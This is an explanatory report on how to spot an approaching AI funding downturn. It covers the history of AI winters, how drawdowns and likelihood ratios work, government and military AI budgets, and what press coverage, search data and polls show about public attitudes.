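# Signs of an approaching AI funding downturn: government spending, public trust, investment and delivered capability

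## What an AI funding downturn is, and what makes a signal of one useful

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply. Most accounts name two. The first, from 1974 to 1980, followed the mathematician James Lighthill's critical report on British AI research and a law that stopped ARPA, the US military's research agency, from funding science without a direct military use. The second, from 1987 to 1993, followed a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. It began when the market collapsed for Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language AI researchers preferred. The phrase "AI winter", a play on nuclear winter, was already in use at a 1984 conference panel on inflated expectations.

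Writers define an AI winter differently. Fortune (2025) described a period in which enthusiasm wanes and investment in AI products, companies and research dries up. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, add slower progress. Writers also disagree about when winters occurred. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen put sixteen published sketches of AI's history on a common scale from −10 to +10 and found that they typically show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, a period that begins after the second winter is usually said to have ended.

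The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that the first AI winter happened. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), he found that membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. He allows that the most visible laboratories, which depended on military contracts, may have suffered. A field can gain members while its largest grants shrink. In a sequel, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh calls the collapse of the late 1980s the real winter and describes it as a two-decade slump.

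An AI funding downturn is a large fall in the amount of money going into AI each year, whether or not the technology stops improving.

### Four quantities that can fall separately

Share prices, private investment, public research money and the pace of technical progress can each fall while the others hold steady, but people who talk about a coming AI winter often treat them as one thing.

Share prices are what buyers pay for existing stakes in listed companies, so a drop doesn't immediately take money from laboratories, but it does make raising new capital harder. Erich Grunewald's *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023) gives the example of British railway shares, which lost about 60% of their value between 1845 and 1850, although the railways still changed the country.

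Private investment is the money that goes into companies through funding rounds, share sales and takeovers. A takeover mostly pays the previous owners, so totals that include takeovers overstate what reaches research. The usual source is the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* shows global corporate investment in AI falling from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that period, so investment fell while the technology advanced.

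Public funding for AI can shrink in one country while it grows in another. Haigh notes that South Korean funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while American programmes were contracting. Technical progress does not follow funding closely either. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, but work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon University became a foundation for later systems. Other researchers kept developing neural networks while funding was scarce, under labels such as "pattern recognition".

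Only money matters for a funding downturn, but deciding which money to count is hard. The AI Index series, the best-known measure of AI investment, covers deals that involve privately held companies. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) explains that the series leaves out large listed technology firms, companies' internal research, public funding and capital expenditure (capex), which here mainly means data centres and chips. The series therefore might not fall if data-centre building collapsed, and it could fall in a bad year for start-ups even while total spending rose.

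### How large a fall counts

The standard measure of a fall is the drawdown, the drop from a peak to the following low as a share of the peak:

drawdown = 1 − (trough ÷ peak)

If yearly investment falls from $100 billion to $60 billion before it recovers, the drawdown is 40%. Nobody can know the final figure until investment starts to rise again.

To forecast a downturn, Grunewald, who worked on AI governance research when he wrote his post, defined it as a drawdown of at least 50% in yearly global AI investment. He gave this a 5% chance of happening by 2030 and listed three earlier falls for comparison. The table adds the fall of 2021–23 and shows the effect of a lower threshold.

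| Case | Drawdown | Counts at 50%? | Counts at 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment in AI, 2014–15 | about 49% | No | Yes |
| Venture and other private investment in crypto companies, 2018–19 | about 48% | No | Yes |
| Investment in solar energy, 2011–13 | about 24% | No | No |
| Corporate investment in AI, 2021–23 | about 44% | No | Yes |

None of the four counts as a downturn at a 50% threshold, but three do at 40%, including the AI slump of 2015, which few people remember as a winter. The choice of threshold therefore determines how often downturns occur under the definition, and so the starting probability for any forecast. Even a 50% threshold would probably include the dot-com bust, although internet use kept growing through the 2000s and hardly anyone speaks of an internet winter. Grunewald conceded to readers that his rule covers more than the word "winter" normally does.

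The 2015 case also rests on weak data. Grunewald's 49% matches Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, which put corporate AI investment at $29.17 billion in 2014 and $14.99 billion in 2015. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* changed those figures to $19.04 billion and $25.43 billion, turning a fall of almost half into a rise of a third. Stanford HAI says this is because its data supplier, Quid, keeps widening the set of companies it tracks. Wider coverage can explain the larger 2015 total, but it does not obviously explain the smaller 2014 one.

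The size of a measured downturn also depends on which year a deal is assigned to. Stanford HAI's 2022 AI Index listed Microsoft's $19.8 billion purchase of Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, among the leading acquisitions of 2021. The 2023 edition listed it as the largest acquisition of 2022. Moving a deal that large from a peak year to the next makes the fall look smaller.

Adjusting for inflation can change whether a borderline drawdown counts as a downturn. The 44% drawdown of 2021–23 is in current dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 12% between those two years, and adjusting for that brings the drawdown to roughly 50%, almost exactly Grunewald's threshold. His definition does not mention this adjustment. A forecast can be scored later only if it names the series, the edition and the treatment of inflation. It is also better to forecast the size of a fall than whether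 it will reach a round number.

### What makes a signal informative

Economists call an indicator leading if it turns before what it signals, coincident if it turns at the same time, and lagging if it turns afterwards. For AI funding, a change in the rules that a funder must follow is a plausible leading indicator, because it affects next year's grants. Companies' current spending on data centres is a coincident indicator. Yearly investment totals lag, partly because of when they are published. Our World in Data updated its series in April 2026 with figures up to 2025 and expects the next update in April 2027, so a fall that began in January 2026 would first appear there about fifteen months later.

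A useful leading indicator must also avoid false alarms, which are warnings not followed by a downturn within the forecast period. Whether a warning is a false alarm therefore depends on the length of that period. A 1984 warning of a collapse that began in 1987 is a false alarm in a two-year forecast but a success in a five-year one.

The likelihood ratio combines hits and false alarms in one number, namely how many times more often a signal appears before a downturn than when none follows:

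likelihood ratio = P(signal, given that a downturn follows) ÷ P(signal, given that none follows)

A forecaster uses it to update odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of a downturn in the next three years, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a certain signal has appeared before 80% of downturns and in 40% of the three-year periods that no downturn followed. Its likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 40%, or 2. If the signal appears, the odds rise to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. The chance has nearly doubled, but a downturn is still unlikely. If the signal does not appear, the likelihood ratio is 20% ÷ 60%, or one third, and the probability drops below 4%.

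Another signal might have appeared before every downturn on record but also in 80% of the quiet periods. Its likelihood ratio would be only 1.25, which would raise the 10% probability to about 12%. People who warn of a winter often quote how frequently a signal preceded downturns but leave out how frequently it appeared in quiet periods. A signal that is nearly always present has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however striking any single instance looks. For example, extravagant promises by researchers preceded both winters, but AI has rarely been without them. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be capable of every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years, and Haigh describes the field as born in hype.

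A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signals together only if the signals are independent given the outcome. Most signals of a funding downturn are not. Share prices, venture funding and companies' building plans all react to the same news about interest rates and earnings. A forecaster who treated three such signals, each with a ratio of 2, as independent would multiply the odds by 8, when the correct multiplier may be little more than 2.

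### Two cases, and different funders

The formula needs rates, and two winters are too few to estimate them well. A signal that precedes only half of all downturns would still appear before both winters a quarter of the time, and one that precedes 30% would do so about 9% of the time. If Haigh is right about the 1970s, only one case remains. The false-alarm rate is no more certain, since it depends on how an analyst divides the decades without a winter into periods. Hindsight also biases the record, because historians who know that funding collapsed look for earlier warnings and have less reason to note the same warnings in an ordinary year. Any likelihood ratio for an AI funding downturn is therefore partly a judgement, and it should stay fairly close to 1 unless there is a separate reason, such as a clear mechanism, to trust the signal.

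The funders have also changed. In the 1960s, according to an account Haigh repeats, ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford, without formal competitive review or any commitment to specific results. Haigh says the field was so vulnerable to government decisions because a few laboratories did most of the work, needed expensive computers, and had produced little with clear commercial potential that might attract other sponsors. Private money played a larger part in the 1980s, when expert-system start-ups multiplied and large firms set up AI groups, but Haigh still calls that boom a government-funded bubble. Fear of Japanese competition had prompted public spending in the United States, Britain and Europe.

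Most AI funding now comes from companies and their investors. In the policy chapter of its 2026 report, Stanford HAI estimates that the US government committed about $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants from 2013 through 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of US private investment in 2025 alone. The balance is different in China, where Stanford HAI cites an estimate that state-run guidance funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

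This change affects how useful the old signals are. In 1973 a vote in Congress could threaten the main source of income of the leading American laboratories, and users' willingness to pay for AI hardly mattered because there was little to buy. Private funders want a return, so revenue, borrowing costs and share prices matter in ways that they did not for ARPA. Those signals have not yet been tested in an AI winter with private investment on this scale. The evidence on how such investors retreat comes mostly from other industries, so the crypto and solar cases are somewhat useful even though there are few of them. Their funding was closer to AI's current funding than AI's funding in the 1970s was, though neither industry depended on a few very large firms paying for data centres out of their own profits.

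## Government and military spending

When one government funds most of a research field, its decisions are the obvious place to look for signs of a coming downturn. Funding usually stops in stages. Officials commission a review, or legislators change the law. Agencies then attach new conditions to their grants, such as a military purpose or a working demonstration by a set date. Researchers who cannot meet the conditions lose their funding at the next renewal. Each stage leaves a public record, and years can pass between the first and the last, so many accounts of the AI winters treat reviews and laws as early warnings.

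The money is harder to follow. In the United States a sum begins as a request from the president, becomes an appropriation when Congress votes for it, and becomes an obligation when an agency signs a contract. Requests are the least reliable guide to spending of the three. Agencies also have considerable freedom to decide which programmes to call AI and which research to call basic or applied. The National Research Council, in *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, called such categories somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence.

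### ALPAC and machine translation

In April 1964 the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them on machine translation. They had paid for about a decade of research, much of it on translating Russian scientific texts into English. ALPAC, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, published its report in November 1966.

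The committee's choice of test largely determined the outcome. Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that its members agreed an agency could justify such research either as an intellectually challenging field relevant to the agency's mission or as work with a clear promise of early savings, better performance or meeting an operational need. They judged machine translation only by the second, practical standard, and it did badly. Government agencies had no vacant posts for translators. One federal translation service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a month. The Air Force's own machine system took 109 days to deliver an edited document, while outside contractors took at least 65. The committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and saw no immediate prospect of any.

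Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, credits the 1966 ALPAC report with ending substantial American funding for the field for about twenty years. The report came late as a warning, though, because funding was already falling. *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, an appendix to the National Academies report, shows that Air Force spending on machine translation fell from $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended that year, and Georgetown University's project received nothing after 1963. Nelson (1967), covering the report for *Science*, wrote that the sponsors had been losing faith and reducing their spending for four or five years.

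The decline would still have been hard to see in the budget at the time. Air Force spending jumped to just over $2 million in 1964, then fell to $680,000 in 1965. Hutchins suspects that as much as two thirds of the Air Force money went on computer equipment, so neither the jump nor the earlier fall reliably measures research spending. The NSF, meanwhile, gave $294,000 to the University of Chicago in May 1965 and $244,000 to Wayne State University a month later. The committee put a decade of federal support at about $20 million, but Hutchins thinks American research received nearer $12–13 million, because the larger figure includes conferences, the committee's own costs and work that had little to do with translation.

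The committee wanted to move some of the money to computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and Pierce asked the NSF to spend $2.5–3 million a year on it. The collapse in translation funding did not spread to the rest of AI. ARPA (later DARPA) was increasing its support for the Stanford laboratory in the same years. An analyst who had taken ALPAC as a sign of a general AI downturn would have been several years early at best.

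### The Mansfield Amendment

Section 203 of U.S. *Public Law 91-121* (1969), usually called the Mansfield Amendment after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield, barred the Department of Defense from funding any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." Because the department's research agency, ARPA, was the main sponsor of American AI, histories of the first AI winter often name the law as a main cause.

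The law had little effect in its first year. The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) had reported that it could end most Defense Department grants at Harvard but probably would not. *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reported that the armed services had reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. Of these, 220 had fiscal 1970 funding, totalling $8.8 million, or about 2% of the department's research funds for the year. ARPA reviewed its own projects under a looser reading of the law and disqualified none. The auditors questioned some of its decisions, including one to keep a $9.6 million project on computer tools for behavioural science, which they thought might belong to the NSF.

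The 2% is an underestimate of what researchers lost, because the services paid for projects in yearly instalments. The 72 projects that the Air Force disqualified cost $3.9 million in fiscal 1970, but they had received nearly $19 million in earlier years and many would probably have received more. The reviewers also had no common guidance, so a project's survival depended heavily on who reviewed it. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of 28 projects that its field offices had rejected, while the Navy at first rejected five of its 200 general physics projects and in the end rejected 47.

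The strict wording applied to one year's appropriations before Congress softened it. The next year's act required only a "potential" relationship to a military function and left the judgement to the Secretary of Defense, according to Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate* (January 1971). Mansfield said he would have preferred no amendment at all.

Section 203 may have mattered more as a way of choosing where to cut. An Air Force official told Physics Today in 1970 that the projects in doubt under the law were worth far less than the reduction already coming in the research budget, and that the service had used the law mainly to decide which programmes to cut. It also mattered whether another agency could take over the abandoned work. The auditors noted that the NSF had asked for more money to do so, but its physics budget rose by $16.2 million between 1969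 and 1970, while the physics budgets of the three other main sponsors fell by $51.3 million.

### The Lighthill report and the American panel

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked James Lighthill for a personal review of AI. He submitted it in 1972, and the council published it in 1973 with comments by other scientists, including a rebuttal from Donald Michie, who led much of the AI work at the University of Edinburgh. Lighthill divided the field into automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two, which was largely robot building. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he saw real gains in factory automation and in psychologists' and neurologists' use of computers, but dismissed most work on AI for its own sake.

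Agar (2020), in *What is science for*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer before he started his supposedly independent report, for which he charged 39 days' work. The Royal Society links that steer to the council's worries about cost. Lighthill already believed that the best research stayed close to practical problems, a view Agar traces through his whole career. A forecaster would therefore have learned most of what mattered in 1971, when a sponsor worried about cost ordered a review, and less from the report published two years later.

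British support for AI is usually said to have ended at most universities as a result. Lighthill disagreed, claiming in a 1982 letter that the reorganisation following his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. That year Peter Swinnerton-Dyer and Roger Needham, a computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. British policy had largely reversed within a decade.

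In the United States, the Department of Defense responded to the Lighthill report by setting up the American Study Group, a panel that included leading AI researchers. The panel raised some of the same doubts and informed George Heilmeier, who went on to direct DARPA. The National Research Council describes funding moving from robotics to research with a defined military mission, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a laboratory that had committed itself to robots. People who were there disagree about how far Lighthill was responsible. The sociologist James Fleck credited him with sharpening the focus of American research, while the AI researcher Saul Amarel said the report "didn't affect this country."

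### Did DARPA cut AI in the 1970s?

The National Research Council found that after Lawrence Roberts took over DARPA's computing office in 1969, the flow of AI money to Carnegie Mellon University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much." This differs from the common account, in which the Mansfield Amendment and Lighthill's criticisms led DARPA to cut AI funding sharply in the mid-1970s. But the demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. Roberts had given AI its own line in the budget, which had to be justified to the Pentagon, the White House and Congress every year.

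The two accounts are partly compatible, because funding can hold steady at the largest laboratories while individual programmes disappear. Speech recognition is the clearest case. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, and he hoped for a second five-year phase. His advisers set a target of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Carnegie Mellon's program, HARPY, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had fully settled in advance how to test the systems. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of the computing office, thought the project had met its main objectives, but some DARPA managers judged it a failure, and the agency dropped the second phase.

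The speech programme had also begun with a false sign of a funding downturn. Roberts started it against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, and the government then put $15 million into it.

The Council's evidence also has limits. Its chapter relies on published accounts, laboratory reports and interviews with leaders of AI research centres, and draws little from the funding agencies' records. Its yearly federal totals start only in 1984. Still, its account of the three centres fits Haigh's finding that the field's membership grew through the 1970s, and the auditors' finding that ARPA disqualified nothing under Section 203. Most likely, DARPA became a more demanding sponsor and robotics and speech suffered, but American AI as a whole did not lose anything close to half its funding. There is stronger evidence of a funding collapse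 in Britain in the 1970s.

### Strategic Computing

Military funding returned on a large scale in 1983, when DARPA announced the Strategic Computing program and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. The program was a response to a large Japanese state project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned, describes the intended result as a machine that would run ten billion instructions per second and see, hear, speak and think like a human.

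DARPA tied the research to three applications, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of that history, notes that each was meant to appeal to a different armed service:

- The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", an assistant in the cockpit.
- The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle.
- The Navy would get software for managing a battle.

Clint Kelly, the manager who helped outline the three applications, chose ones that seemed achievable with the coming technology and would interest the military services, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The choice won support and gave the sponsors three public tests of whether their money was producing anything.

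About 60% of the program's funds went to industry. Of its 30 prime contractors in software and AI, more than 20 were established defence firms. They had difficulty meeting the milestones, sometimes because the AI did not work well enough and sometimes because they could not integrate it into larger systems. DARPA had dropped the land vehicle by the end of 1987, the year Jacob Schwartz took over the computing office. He did not think AI was the next wave of technology, and he wanted DARPA to fund the technology that was.

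The National Research Council reprints figures for federal AI research, compiled in 1992, that cover the last years of the boom. The Strategic Computing row in the table is the published total with the program minus the total without it.

| Federal AI research ($ million) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
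| All except Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| DARPA, applied research | 56 | 78 | 138 | 135.5 | 151 |
| DARPA, basic research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| Civilian agencies, basic research | 12 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 35 |

Total government funding for AI more than doubled in four years and was still rising in 1988, a year after the second AI winter is usually said to have begun. The signs of trouble were in how the money was spent and who supplied it. DARPA's basic research funding, the kind that had built the leading university laboratories, fell by 18% in 1988, from $44 million to $36 million. Applied research rose from 58% of the total in 1984 to 69% in 1988, so a growing share of AI funding depended on projects with deadlines. DARPA alone supplied $187 million of the $274 million total, so a decision by that one agency could affect most of the field.

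These figures are a weaker warning than they first appear. The $8 million DARPA cut from basic research was about 3% of all federal AI funding, and civilian agencies added $8.5 million to their own basic research that year. Strategic Computing funding had already fallen by a fifth in 1987 and recovered in 1988, so an analyst who raised the alarm at the first drop would have looked wrong a year later. The table dates from 1992, so analysts could not have used it at the time. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that Schwartz cut AI "deeply and brutally", yet DARPA's combined spending on basic and applied AI research rose from $179.5 million to $187 million in his first full year. Either most of his cuts came after 1988 or they fell on the basic research that mattered most to academic researchers.

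Growth in total government AI spending fell from 60% in 1986 to 2% in 1987. Laboratories and start-ups that had hired for rapid growth would have felt this as a shock, even though spending still rose slightly.

### After 1988

The Council's tables stop in 1988, and no comparable figures follow them. The nearest official number is DARPA's information sciences budget, which covered the agency's remaining basic research in AI along with work on software, microelectronics and human-computer interfaces. It fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a drop of 37%, or about 45% after inflation. That is short of Grunewald's 50% threshold, and the budget covers only part of what DARPA spent. Another DARPA programme, for applied work on intelligent systems and software, received about $60 million in 1995. Some AI research had also moved under other names, so funding labelled "AI" fell more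 than funding for the research itself.

Official warnings have a mixed record. ALPAC's report followed years of declining support for translation and had little effect on the rest of AI. In its first year, the Mansfield Amendment barely affected ARPA's projects. Lighthill's report preceded a real contraction, though mainly in Britain. In 1985 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called expert systems the first real commercial products of AI research but found several serious weaknesses in them. Federal funding kept rising for at least three years afterward. Commissioned reviews and new laws are some evidence of a coming downturn, but the known false alarms make that evidence weak. Missed milestones in a programme with a single dominant sponsor probably deserve more weight, because they give that sponsor a concrete reason to stop funding it.

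### Public budgets today

Official AI spending remains hard to add up. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, which it listed as a separate category for the first time. Most of that was for hardware, including about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, so the total is a poor measure of spending on AI research. It could rise in a later request because the Pentagon plans to buy more drones, even if research funding falls. Any comparison between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027 needs to separate hardware from research.

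On the civilian side, the White House's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut the NSF's budget by 57%, to $3.9 billion, while keeping its AI research funding roughly level. Congress rejected most of that cut. Had it gone through, figures for federal AI spending would have looked steady, hiding the loss of much of the support for related computer science, mathematics and statistics.

Both sums are small compared with private investment. The federal AI contracts and grants that Stanford HAI counted average $1.7 billion a year, about 0.6% of US private investment in AI in 2025. Even the Pentagon's $13.4 billion, which includes drones, would be less than 5% of that investment.

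Public spending plans can reverse quickly, as Britain's recently did. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that it said its predecessor had not funded, including an £800 million supercomputer at Edinburgh and £500 million for AI computing. In June 2025 it restored the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million and set aside £2 billion for its AI action plan over several years. Treating the 2024 decision as the start of a British AI downturn would have been a mistake. The decision had more to do with the state of the public finances than with any judgement about AI.

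In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, of which €150 billion was to come from private investors. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres. A shortfall would therefore be as much a sign of European companies holding back as of European governments doing so.

The state plays a larger part in China. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that state-run guidance funds invested nearly $8 billion a year in AI on average up to 2023, and in January 2025 China added a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. These funds buy stakes in companies, often alongside private investors, so they are closer to venture capital than to the research grants that DARPA gave in the 1960s. Cuts by the Chinese state could hurt Chinese AI companies more than similar cuts by Washington would hurt American ones. They would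 also be harder to see, because local governments run many of the funds and publish their results unevenly.

### What a cut could do now

Government research funding still matters most to universities. A deep cut would reduce the number of doctoral students and the range of ideas explored, but it would take a long time to affect products. The speech software that Dragon Systems released in 1997 grew out of work that DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon between 1971 and 1975. If that delay of more than twenty years is at all typical, a fall in research grants today would be of very little use for forecasting AI investment over the next three years, though it might help forecast technical progress much later.

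The US government also buys AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The four ceilings total about 0.3% of a year's private AI investment in the United States, and actual spending may be lower, so cancelling the contracts would barely change total AI funding. Smaller defence contractors are more exposed to cuts. In the 1980s the makers of Lisp machines depended partly on Strategic Computing, although cheaper workstations did much to ruin them.

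The US military now depends on AI companies more than they depend on it. *Are We Due for an AI Winter?*, a 2023 essay in The National Interest, argued that the military relied on private companies as its main source of new AI and had no plan for a collapse in commercial investment. It called for the Pentagon to back alternatives, such as systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. AI models have improved greatly since then, but the military still depends on commercial suppliers, and a private downturn could leave the Pentagon without some it had counted on.

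Governments can reduce private investment without cutting any budget, by restricting chip exports or, at state level, limiting new data centres. Forecasters who track only appropriations would miss these policies.

The state might also act as a backstop by guaranteeing loans, buying computing capacity or taking stakes in companies that private investors had abandoned. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance AI infrastructure, then said the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI at the time, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Such statements are easy to make while investors are still willing to lend. If private funding fell sharply, governments that consider AI a matter of national security would come under pressure to step in, and public spending on AI could rise during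 a downturn.

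## Public trust, interest and opposition

The public can affect private AI funding more directly than it can affect government budgets. People buy AI products, elect the legislators who regulate them and live near the data centres that run them. Public sentiment towards AI is of at least four kinds, which researchers measure in different ways, though commentators often treat them as one.

Attention is how much people notice AI, whether or not they like it. Researchers measure it by counting newspaper articles or using Google Trends, Google's data on what people search for. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes AI charts based on Google Trends. It explains in *Google Trends Data* that the data come from a largely unfiltered, anonymised sample of searches, grouped into topics so that different spellings and languages count together. Google Trends counts a search prompted by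 fear the same as one by a likely customer.

Trust in AI means believing the output of AI systems and expecting companies to use AI responsibly. It is separate from believing that AI is useful. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers both, using a yearly survey with Bentley University that measures whether people trust businesses with AI and whether they think AI does particular tasks worse than a person, about as well, or better.

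Political opposition is the wish to restrict AI or keep its data centers away. Pollsters ask about it, as in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It also shows up in bills, ballot results and abandoned projects, which are better evidence than survey answers because people had to act to produce them.

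### How opinion reaches the money

Researchers at Google and Ipsos surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020), which says that public opinion influences product adoption, commercial development, research funding and regulation. Customers can affect funding fastest, because if they cancel subscriptions, revenue falls within months and investors lower their expectations. Voters act more slowly, through legislators who can forbid some uses of AI or make it more expensive to release a product. Local residents can stop a single project by persuading a council to refuse a permit, even if most of the country would have allowed it.

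Distrust of AI can predict lost customers or regulation, depending on the reason for it. People who think a chatbot's answers are unreliable have little reason to pay for it, while people who think AI will take their jobs may use it every day and still vote to restrict it. A survey question about whether people are "concerned" doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

Gallup's questions better separate doubts about AI's abilities, which are easing, from fear of its effects, which is growing. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who said AI performs worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Americans still rate AI below people on every task that Gallup asked about in both years. Over the past year, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 73% to 79%.

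### Press coverage in the last winter

Newspapers provide the longest record of attention to AI. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI. Three paid online workers rated how closely each paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which of a list of hopes and fears it expressed.

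The share of articles discussing AI fell from about 1987 and reached its lowest point in 1995, two years after the second winter is usually said to have ended. It began to rise sharply only in late 2009. Coverage was therefore a coincident indicator of the downturn and a lagging indicator of the recovery. The full articles start in 1986, so they cannot show whether coverage had peaked before then.

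The tone of the articles gave no warning. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The workers agreed about tone only 70% of the time, so they could have missed small changes, but a general turn against AI should have been visible.

Specific fears are more informative. Worry that AI was not making enough progress peaked in 1988. Speakers at the 1984 panel had expected pessimism to reach the press before it reached funders. That was roughly right for federal money, which was still rising in 1988, but not for buyers of Lisp machines, who had already left the market. By contrast, in the 2010s, when interest in the field was booming, worry about losing control of AI appeared in more than three times as large a share of AI articles as in the 1980s.

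This supports the distinction between doubting AI's abilities and fearing them, though the evidence comes from one newspaper and one winter. The counts are also small, as Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years. They counted a fear as present if even one worker marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern.

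### The 2021 warning from search data

*AI Winter Is Coming?*, a March 2021 post on the AI Futures blog, tried to use public attention as a leading indicator. A research programme at the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden ran the blog. Its web address now belongs to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, which did not publish the post.

The writers blamed earlier winters on inflated expectations among academics and a backlash when results fell short. They gave three reasons to expect the next one to be different. Large private companies now played a much bigger part than government-funded institutes. Consumer products such as search engines and smart speakers already used AI and worked well enough to hold people's interest even if funding for basic research collapsed. Research had also spread far beyond a few elite universities.

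Private investors usually want a return, the writers wrote, which depends on consumers who want AI products and workers who can build them. Both depend on public interest. They concluded that public opinion would play a larger part in causing the next AI winter, or at least be a better proxy for it, than in the past.

The paper also looked at Google searches for AI terms, which had grown quickly for ten years, and fastest in countries where GDP per person was above $40,000. But growth had slowed, and in those countries interest seemed to have been flat for two years while funding kept climbing. The paper called this "a first falling leaf", but added that it might not be enough to predict a winter with certainty.

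The argument has a gap, because if AI products work well enough to hold people's interest, that is a reason to expect no AI winter. Flat search interest is also ambiguous, since people stop looking up a product once they are used to it. The post's forecast included no date or size for the fall, so nobody can score it strictly.

Investment did fall soon afterwards, by 44% from 2021 to 2023, so the post's prediction was correct if a downturn means a drop of at least 40%, but a false alarm if it means at least 50%. Public boredom, the cause proposed in the post, fits the events poorly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it became the fastest-growing application of all time, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), so public interest was rising sharply while yearly investment was still falling. Higher interest rates, which hurt start-ups in every field in 2022, probably explain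 more of the drop.

Attention has stayed high since. *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States*, by an analyst who publishes as scanback, found that only YouTube and American football now outrank AI in US searches. No one could have predicted from the 2021 search data that a product would cause this much interest within two years.

By 2024 some market watchers were treating high search interest as a warning. In June of that year CoinDesk's *AI-Related Coins Slide as Google Search Shows Peak Retail Investor Interest* (2024) noted that spikes in crypto searches had come at major market tops, and suggested that the same was happening to tokens supposedly linked to AI, which had lost more than 20% in a week. That may have been a fair comment on the tokens, but it would have failed as a guide to AI funding, because investment was far higher in 2025 than in 2023. Search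 interest is almost useless as a signal if forecasters treat both flat and record levels as warnings.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, runs the best-known opinion series. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the yearly results, in percent, from its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

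| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Equally both | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

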